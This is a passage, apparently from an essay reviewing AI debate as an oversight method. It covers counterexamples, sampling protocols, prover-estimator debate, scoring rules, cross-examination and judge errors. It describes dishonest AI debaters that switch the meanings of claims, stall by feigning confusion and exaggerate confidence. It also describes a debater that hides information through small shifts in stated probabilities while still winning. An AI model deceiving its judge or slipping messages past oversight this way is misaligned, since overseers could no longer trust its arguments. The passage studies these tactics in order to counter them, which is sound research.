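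| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | An infinite family of point sets | A proof that the sets keep having enough pairs as they grow |
| Exponential-time hypothesis | 1999 | One algorithm | A proof that the algorithm is correct and fast enough on every input |

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the easiest to check. The first of its three coordinates is (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy). Substituting the three points gives:

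- at (0, 0, −1/4): −1/4 + 0 = −1/4
- at (1, −3/2, 13/2): −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- at (−1, 3/2, 13/2): −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

The other two coordinates are 0 at all three points, so the map sends all of them to the same place. The map was hard to find. By the formula that Tao gives on What's new, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also explains the idea behind the map. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different linear factors comes from three such products, since any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial. The map is a carefully chosen version of this multiplication, which is why three points can have the same image.

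The formula refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote in July, so the formula would not have refuted a debater who had defended only that case.

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, states it as the claim that, for any ε > 0, a large set of n points has no more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. With the quantifiers written out, this is:

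- ∀ε > 0 ∃N: every set of n ≥ N points has at most n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart.

The unit distance conjecture says that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that any n ≥ N points in the plane have at most n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because a defender can always say that N is larger. A refutation has to give one ε and arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed the limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shortened version of a proof by an internal OpenAI model that does this. In the shortened version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger. Even with that exponent, doubling the number of points increases the number of unit-distance pairs per point by only about 1%, so nobody could confirm the result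 by drawing points and counting pairs.

Checking this refutation means following a proof. The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* verified the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Another team's version has about 33,000 lines. Both versions assume the same two earlier theorems.

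How hard the refutation was to find depended partly on what people believed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that belief in the conjecture held people back. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports four conditions that Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, says a human discoverer would have had to meet: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove the conjecture against Erdős's opinion, wanting to extend the original construction to other number systems, and knowing a specialized branch of number theory. The AI met all four. Timothy Gowers first thought that the model had proved the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine patience and trial and error leading to a disproof, whereas a proof would have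 required deep insight.

A model may fail to find a counterexample simply because it assigns a low probability to one existing and doesn't search much. In debate, rewarding a second model for finding one gives it an incentive to search, whatever probability it assigns.

The exponential-time hypothesis is a some-every claim. It says that some constant c limits the speed of every algorithm for 3-SAT. Refuting it requires a faster algorithm for each c, and a single algorithm is enough for all of them if its exponent grows more slowly than n. To count as a counterexample, the algorithm must give the right answer within its time limit on every input. Both requirements are universal claims about an infinite domain, so they need a proof. Testing cannot replace the proof, because OpenAI's algorithm just searches exhaustively on any input that a computer could hold.

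An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's version on October 16, without human input. According to Anthropic, this took 14 million output tokens (word fragments), about as much text as a hundred novels. The website that hosts the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Readers can trust the result without understanding all of it, because Lean can check the steps.

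Someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that it states the result correctly, with a somewhat weaker running-time bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Simpler proofs also made checking easier for human readers. Computational Complexity reported on October 28 that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs written for simplicity, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted another simpler refutation a month later.

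In a debate, the formula that refutes the Jacobian conjecture would end the argument almost at once. The other two refutations would lead to a dispute over whether every step of a long proof is sound. Lean can settle that dispute, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by alleging a mistake it can't locate. Arguments about caffeine or job-training schemes have no comparable check, so even an honest debater with a real counterexample may need a long argument to show that it is one.

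### How often models find counterexamples

Finding an input that makes a faulty program fail is a more ordinary test than refuting a famous conjecture, which most debates will not involve. Models found such inputs for fewer than 9% of the programs on REFUTE, the benchmark by Sinha and colleagues, and averaged 63.8% on the newer VIBEPASS. About a quarter of the valid inputs they produced on VIBEPASS failed to expose the fault, so the models often understood which inputs a program accepts without finding one that breaks it.

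A debater can beat these rates if it can try several inputs before presenting one. If each attempt had an independent 63.8% chance of success, three attempts would find a counterexample 95% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a program may make the same mistake each time. The debater also has to recognize when an input is a counterexample, which is harder when the program returns a wrong output than when it crashes.

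Both benchmarks include only faults that people already had some way to identify. If nobody has found the single input that crashes a program, that program can't appear in either benchmark, because nobody would know to label it as faulty. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about such programs, and they probably overstate how often a debater could refute a false claim that a program has no fault.

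Better models also don't automatically favor the honest debater. If both debaters are copies of one model, an improvement that lets the honest one search a longer argument may also let the dishonest one write a longer argument. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure how often a model finds the flaw in false arguments written by an equally capable model, and how that rate changes as the arguments get longer. Success on faulty programs written for a contest doesn't measure this, because their authors were trying to get them right.

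## Claims about most cases, proportions and probabilities

"Most of the firm's 20 employees are qualified to drive the truck" is true if at least 11 of them are. An opponent who names one employee who isn't qualified hasn't refuted the claim, because it allows up to nine exceptions. Refuting it takes ten exceptions, and so ten lookups. Refuting the same kind of claim about a million items would take half a million lookups.

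A random sample can refute such a claim with much less work, though not with certainty. Suppose Alice claims that an update works on 90% of phones. Bob tests 20 phones at random, and the update fails on ten of them. If Alice were right, the chance of a result at least this bad would be about 7 in a million. Popper conceded that even a very improbable result doesn't strictly contradict a claim about probability, so the debaters need to agree on a threshold for refutation before the test.

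Who picks the phones also matters. If Alice had said "every phone", Bob could search for a failure and present it. But ten failures that he picked out of thousands of phones don't show what proportion fail. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2024, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, lets debaters who distrust each other draw at random. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. The result is random if at least one of them chose at random.

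### Two thirds of the papers

Bob needs fewer checks if Alice has to say which items she is counting. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice has to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice lists 66 of them as correct and supportive. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers really qualify, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. In fractions, the calculation is:

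- 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers are misreported, at the least.
- (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 of the papers she cites are misreported, at the least.

Bob therefore has about a 1/4 chance of catching her if he checks one of the cited papers at random, even if he doesn't know beforehand which ones she misreported. With 17 random checks, his chance rises to 99%, and it would be about the same if there were 99,000 papers.

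If Alice lists the papers that she says support her, her claim changes from "Most papers support me" to "There is a set of more than half the papers such that every paper in it supports me". This is a some-every claim, so Alice names the set and Bob picks a member. One exception is enough to refute her list, although a different majority might still support her. Without a list, it would take a random sample of about 180 papers to tell whether the share that supports her is two thirds or one half, with a 1% risk of error.

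The saving depends on an honest Alice making no mistakes, and Li and colleagues assume that she can answer every sub-claim correctly. If she has misread two of her 66 papers, 17 random checks have a 41% chance of hitting at least one of them. A more forgiving judge could count the failed checks, since about 3% would fail for this honest list and at least a quarter for a dishonest one.

If Alice instead claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single misreported paper would remove her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

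| Papers Alice cites, out of 99 | Fewest she has misreported if there is no majority | Chance that one check finds one of these |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond majorities using fractional block sensitivity, a precise measure of how easily a few false sub-claims can overturn a conclusion.

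Suppose Alice has divided her claim into q sub-claims and stated whether each is true. A block is any set of sub-claims. It is sensitive if reversing all her answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

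- minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive block.

(The usual definition is a maximum over weights on the blocks instead. A theorem about linear programs guarantees that the two numbers are equal.)

Bob also uses the weights to sample, picking each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she misreported form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would give the true conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of its members with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight.

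| Alice's claim | Smallest sensitive blocks | Best weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All q hold | Each sub-claim by itself | 1 on each | q |
| None of the q holds | Each sub-claim by itself | 1 on each | q |
| At least one holds, and she names it | The one she names | 1 on that one, 0 on the rest | 1 |
| Most hold, and she says two thirds do | Any q/6 of those she cites | 6/q on each of the 2q/3 she cites | 4 |

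By this measure, false existential claims are the easiest to catch and false universal claims are the hardest. For an existential claim, Alice has to name an item, and Bob checks it. Popper's asymmetry gives the opposite order because it concerns what a counterexample refutes once someone has it, whereas this measure assumes that Bob has no idea where to look.

### The protocol and its guarantee

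Before the debate, the debaters agree on a number of levels d, a limit ρ for the sensitivity, and a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice states her answer.
2. She divides the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If her answers don't add up to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
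4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random according to the weights. That becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge decides the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the judge's.

Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she knows the right answers and can divide the claim within the limit at every level. If her original answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another false answer at each level, so over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

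If the argument has three levels and each claim requires at least two-thirds of its 99 sub-claims to be true, this probability is 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times would raise Bob's chance of catching her at least once to 99%. The complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom level, but nobody has to check them all.

Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he doesn't have to know which are false. A computer program could do his calculation and random draw, which weakens the case for using a second AI on claims of this kind. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that, for calculations everybody can write down in advance, a judge can spot-check a single AI's answers if the result would still hold with a small fraction of them wrong. If the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all.

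No other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step of an argument and the questions at the bottom are all different. Li and colleagues prove that a checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers from the judge to be right with probability 1 − ε. In the example where ρᵈ is 64, a 1% risk of error requires at least 63 answers. If the checker asks fewer questions, however it spreads them, some set of bottom-level answers would reverse the conclusion and the checker would miss it too often.

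This minimum counts both the answers that Bob needs and the judge's checks. In doubly-efficient debate the judge needs to ask only one question, but the debaters then have to work through the entire tree. The proof also treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can ask for judgments but has no information about how people reach them. A protocol that exploited some regularity in those judgments might need fewer of them.

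### True claims that the limit excludes

Suppose a program doesn't crash on any of its million possible inputs, and Alice honestly says so, with one sub-claim for each input. The sensitivity is a million. If the limit is 4, she loses as soon as Bob points out that the sensitivity exceeds it, even though her claim is true and he has no counterexample.

She could instead split the inputs in half, which has a sensitivity of only 2, and keep halving. But reaching a single input takes 20 levels, and 2²⁰ is again about a million. If she were lying about one input, Bob would have about a one-in-a-million chance of catching her, the same as in the debate about the missing string. The developer can therefore exclude the claim or run millions of debates.

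An ordinary proof that needs every step has the same problem, since 1,000 steps give it a sensitivity of 1,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and keeping debate for the less exact ones. An honest Alice with a formal proof that her program never crashes would then avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues defend the limit as a natural restriction when people judge the sub-claims, because human judgments are imprecise. A judge who misjudges 2% of papers has only a 36% chance of being right about all 50 papers in a majority of 50 to 49. This is a good reason to distrust such a narrow majority, but it hardly applies to a million test runs, because a computer rarely makes mistakes in recording whether a program crashed.

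The limit is also unnecessary when Bob could easily find any exception. If Alice says that every employee has signed a contract, Bob can search the records for a missing signature, and the original debate game works well. The new protocol does not use Bob's ability to find exceptions, and Li and colleagues leave open whether another version could use it.

Repetition can make the individual judgments more reliable. *How to Avoid Debate* proposes rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if they all share a misconception, the majority is no better than one of them. However reliably people judge each input, a universal claim about a million inputs still depends on all of them.

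### Prover-estimator debate

The restriction to arguments that tolerate small errors comes from prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras first published in 2025. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

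In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will differ from his previous one, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally exposes an error gains more than she lost through Bob's earlier evasions.

This version moves the burden of proof to Alice in obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, she claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none between X and its square root. Only the smaller of its two primes is below the square root, so Bob knows that exactly one claim is false. Under the older rules, he would have had to find it. Here he can give each claim a 50% chance of being true and say that they are never both true, which makes Alice's conclusion 0% likely.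 To gain anything, Alice has to say which of the two 50% figures is too high or too low. She knows no more than Bob does, so she would be right half the time, and her expected gain is zero.

An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls an argument ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

- If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

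The errors may be related in any way. The stability condition is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ when all the answers are correct, so a two-thirds majority is 4-stable. The first version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

Only the guarantee that an honest Alice can win depends on stability. Suppose she truthfully claims that all 99 papers support her. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one doesn't, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His estimates imply that her conclusion is certainly false, yet the probability he gives for each paper supporting her is 98/99, only about 1% too low. Alice can correctly object that his probability for one of the papers is too low, but she gains almost nothing by it. Her true argument looks much like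 the false one about RSA-2048, where Bob was right to spread his doubt over the sub-claims.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds without stability. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because an unstable argument earns no reward whether it is true or false. A safety method should err in this direction, but requiring stability could exclude many arguments. In a comment on the post, Beth Barnes points out that it rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. She would like a protocol that could recognize when the debaters would easily have found a flaw if one existed.

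Under the earlier definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. They left open how often such evidence is available, and whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

The newer protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. Under it, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's success against lies is guaranteed only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

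So far there is little evidence on whether models can learn to play the estimator. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60% with the smallest model. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable feedback among their limitations, so the experiment doesn't show how more capable models would do. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

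### Why rewarding wins encourages overconfidence

If the judge awards a debate to whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, training that rewards wins would teach debaters to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

They instead propose a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect the highest score when they state the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who states probability p scores ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. In 100 debates like this one, the two debaters would on average score as follows.

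- In the 98 debates where the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.020 points on the honest one each time, or 1.97 in total.
- In the 2 where it is false, the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.30 points each time, or 10.6 in total.

The honest debater finishes 8.6 points ahead despite losing 98 of the 100 debates. The scoring removes the incentive to exaggerate only if training rewards the points themselves. Converting each score back into a win or a loss would restore that incentive.

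Guan and Hou used another proper rule, the Brier score, which penalizes a debater by (y − p)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the true probability is π, the expected penalty is

- π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π),

which is smallest when p = π. But saying 99.99% instead of 98% adds only about 0.0004 to the expected penalty, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. The logarithmic rule punishes this kind of overconfidence much more heavily.

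Barnes and Christiano also noticed that separate probabilities can misrepresent what a debater knows. If either claim A or claim B might be true, but not both, giving each 50% leaves out the conflict between them. They have the debater state the probability of B assuming A is true, which is 0% here.

Scoring rules need an outcome to score against. If the disputed claim is itself a probability, such as the share of people who would see a flaw in a study, the judge has to compare it with a sample and allow some margin of error. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can exploit this margin by shifting many stated probabilities slightly to pass on information about an unrelated matter, while still winning honestly on the question under debate. They propose looking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which makes such shifts easier to detect but gives the judge more work.

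### Many weak pieces of evidence

The rule that a debater wins by refuting a single point is harder to apply to an argument that combines several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case, as Irving and colleagues noted in 2018.

Suppose Alice has five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if her claim is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, the five pieces raise them to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If Bob shows that one piece is no evidence either way, the odds fall to 81 to 1, and the claim is still 98.8% likely. A judge who decided for Bob on that basis would usually be rejecting a true claim.

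Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Alice would say that each piece of evidence, taken alone, makes her claim 75% likely. Bob could no longer win by pointing out that a piece is inconclusive, because she has already said so. He would have to show that 75% is too high, or that the pieces aren't independent. If all five come from the same witness repeating one story, they support the claim no more than one piece does, and it is still only 75% likely.

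A debate about the combined evidence can still narrow to one point if the combination is simple. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarizes all the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine by an operation like addition, as log odds do for independent evidence, but they are unsure about other cases. They also expect people to find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and think such debates would need experiments before anyone could rely on them.

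## Whether the judge can see and believe the counterexample

An honest debater who has found a counterexample can still lose. In the 2018 image experiment, the debaters could often see one but had no way under the rules to show it to the judge.

### Evidence that the rules leave out

Irving and colleagues had trained the judge to identify handwritten digits from a few inked pixels picked at random. From six random pixels of a new image, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked three pixels each and the dishonest one had to commit to a wrong digit, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Part of each increase is due to the commitment, which left the judge only two digits to compare.

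With random pixels, the judge mixed up many different pairs of digits, but in the debates most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. The ban on revealing blank pixels could cause this, as a digital clock illustrates. An 8 lights all seven segments of the display, so "This is an 8" is a universal claim about the segments, and one dark segment refutes it. A 5 leaves two segments dark, but if the debaters may reveal only lit segments, the honest one has nothing useful to reveal, because every lit segment of a 5 is also lit in an 8.

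| False claim | True digits that no lit segment rules out |
|---|---|
| It is an 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| It is a 9 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| It is a 0 | 1, 7 |
| It is a 3 | 1, 7 |
| It is a 4 | 1 |
| It is a 6 | 5 |
| It is a 7 | 1 |

The table assumes a display that uses six segments for the 6, six for the 9, and three for the 7. There are 90 ways to falsely claim that one digit is another. Lit segments cannot refute 21 of them, and 14 of those 21 are claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A single dark segment would refute any of the 21. Handwritten digits are less regular than those on a clock, so confirming this explanation would take a second run that allows blank pixels.

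Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which debaters use argument to make up for a strict limit on evidence. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. They can talk freely and draw rectangles, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is no green there. If she were lying, Bob could prove it by revealing a green pixel there, so the judge can take his failure to do so as an admission that there is none. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie when they played the game informally, but they ran no formal test.

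### What a quote can refute

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) limited the evidence to quotes. People, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes from the story. The software highlighted the quotes, so the judge knew they were genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies, where one person argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time.

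A genuine quote can refute "The story never says that Kessler stole the map", but not "The story says somewhere that Kessler stole the map", because a passage that doesn't mention the theft leaves open that another one does. The honest debater could refute the second claim only by showing the judge the entire story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and two debaters quoting as much as possible would need 56 rounds to get through one. Each extra round also lowered the judge's score by 0.05, so 55 extra rounds would lower it by 2.75, while flipping a coin at the start would lower it by only 1. The actual debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story.

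The honest debater therefore has to ask where the story says what its opponent claims. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instructed each debater, a language model, to point out when its opponent had offered no quotes. A program searched the story for every quote and flagged any that it couldn't find.

Such a program confirms only that the words occur in the story, not that the story asserts them. If a character says "I never claimed that Kessler stole the map", the last four words are a genuine quote. The program also ignored punctuation, so the question "Kessler stole the map?" could be quoted as a statement. The opponent can correct either impression by quoting the full sentence, if it fits within the limit.

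Judges can also read too much into what the evidence leaves out. *LLMpedia* (2026) used a language model to check claims about encyclopedia subjects against written evidence, with an explicit rule that evidence doesn't refute a claim it doesn't mention. Without this rule, the model confuses unmentioned claims with refuted ones and marks too many as false. The instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allow a "no" only when the evidence is complete for exactly what the question asks about. A complete list of a firm's employees for 2024 can show that Dana did not work there in 2024, but not that she never did. A judge who has seen only 3.5% of a story has far less than complete evidence.

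### Claims that change their meaning

In OpenAI's physics debates, debaters could tell the judge whatever they liked in a few hundred characters, but the two sides could disagree about what the words meant. One debate was about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

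A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so letting the air out barely changes the total displacement. Suppose 920 grams of ice surround a 200-cubic-centimeter bubble that is entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 920 cubic centimeters of water, with the air accounting for 200 and the ice for 720. Once water fills the bubble, the ice sinks until it displaces the full 920 by itself.

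| Meaning of "its displacement" | Before | After | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That of the ice alone | 720 cm³ | 920 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| That of the ice and the air | 920 cm³ | 920 cm³ | False | Would follow |

The dishonest debater can say it meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputes the increase, or the ice and the air if the honest debater disputes the spill. Each challenge would succeed against one meaning, so the dishonest debater picks the other. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone asserts a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

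Explaining the switch in meaning to the judge sometimes worked, but not reliably. An objection could have at most 250 characters, and the judge had to keep both meanings in mind to follow it. The judge also couldn't simply rule against ambiguous claims, because the honest debater inevitably made some too. With a word like "never", the opponent can ask for the time period and get a usable answer. But some concepts take more text to define than the judge has time to read. Dishonest debaters also used the need for definitions to stall. When one was asked what would happen if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied, it pretended not to know what "varied" meant and asked a question of its own.

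### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. Because AI debaters are programs, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent saved right after the opponent made its argument. The copy doesn't yet know which part of the argument the honest debater will challenge. The honest debater asks it whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy answers that the word means the ice alone, the honest debater challenges the conclusion that water spills over. If the copy answers that the word includes the air, the honest debater challenges the increase. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the exchange that a debater chooses to present.

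In theory, cross-examination raises the limit of what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. When a calculation's intermediate results are too long for the judge to read, a dishonest debater who isn't cross-examined can describe the halfway result vaguely and fill in the details after seeing which half the opponent disputes. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask for any single digit of that result from a copy of the dishonest debater that has seen nothing of the later debate. The dishonest debater must therefore fix the entire calculation in advance, as if it had written everything down.

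Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples but also listed problems. A debater might be so evasive that its answers neither commit it to anything nor contradict one another. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. The dishonest debater's copies have to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to the honest debater, which is itself a copy of the same model. Human debaters can't be copied at all. One substitute the researchers proposed but had not tried was to send a teammate out of the room and later compare the two teammates' answers.

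Their rules also let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it prefers. Suppose an honest model words 5% of its answers so carelessly that they look like contradictions. The chance of at least one such answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A dishonest debater could then often show the judge an apparent contradiction in an honest argument. Requiring it to show all ten answers would remove most of this advantage, but the judge would have more to read.

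### Redefining the counterexample away

A debater can also change a definition openly, after seeing the counterexample. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics who worked with Popper in London, examined this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils. They discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the formula is:

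- V − E + F = 2.

A cube satisfies Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a pupil proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A second pupil replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. When the class finds more exceptions, the second pupil changes the definition again to exclude them. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It protects the formula from every counterexample, but only because "polyhedron" gradually comes to mean a solid that satisfies the formula.

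Lakatos thought it better to go back to the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. The proof in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which can't be done with a hollow cube. Mathematicians can then make this step a condition of the theorem, and they learn why the formula holds where it does. In a debate, however, the improved theorem is a new claim, so the debater who asserted the formula for all polyhedra has still lost, just as Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii.

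The judge's task is difficult because claimants are sometimes right that their claim never covered the case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, includes an audit of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with written instructions and automatic tests. An automated review found faults in 646 of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. One task asks for a series of dates that includes the first and last days. From January 1 to January 10 that makes ten dates, but the test expects nine. A program that produces ten dates follows the instructions but fails the test, so a critic who points to the failure and a defender who points to the instructions are both telling the truth.

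This ambiguity had spoiled an earlier experiment by the same team. On the original tasks, judges who had read a debate accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, while judges who saw only the solution accepted 30%. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty instructions and tests. For their main experiments, they chose tasks where everyone could agree on what counts as a failure.

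### Judges who miss a true counterexample

Even a clear counterexample doesn't help if the judge overlooks it. Judges of the debates with verified quotes gave about two dozen wrong verdicts. In 38% of these, according to Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had made a clear argument that the judge didn't catch. In 29%, the dishonest debater had played to a mistaken intuition of the judge's, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The honest debater was often at fault too, and failed to use important evidence in 46% of the cases. (One verdict could fall into several categories.)

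Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A counterexample to something the judge firmly believes may therefore look like a trick. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who had proved good at judging.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether language models would recognize a counterexample. One debater wrote a solution to a problem. A second, the critic, said whether it agreed, and the two then argued. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a consultancy in which only the first debater argued. The problems were 976 programming tasks from contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. The judge could see both the problem and the solution, so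 its verdict did not depend on hidden evidence.

| Debaters / judge | Problems | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | +15.7 |
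| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | −0.2 |

The arrows run from consultancy to debate, and the percentages are shares of all verdicts. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge recognizes right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The judge's accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for the first three pairs and by about 1 point for the other two. Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to reject more wrong solutions, while the rate at which they rejected right ones hardly changed. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly three in five of those wrong programs after a consultancy and one in three after a debate.

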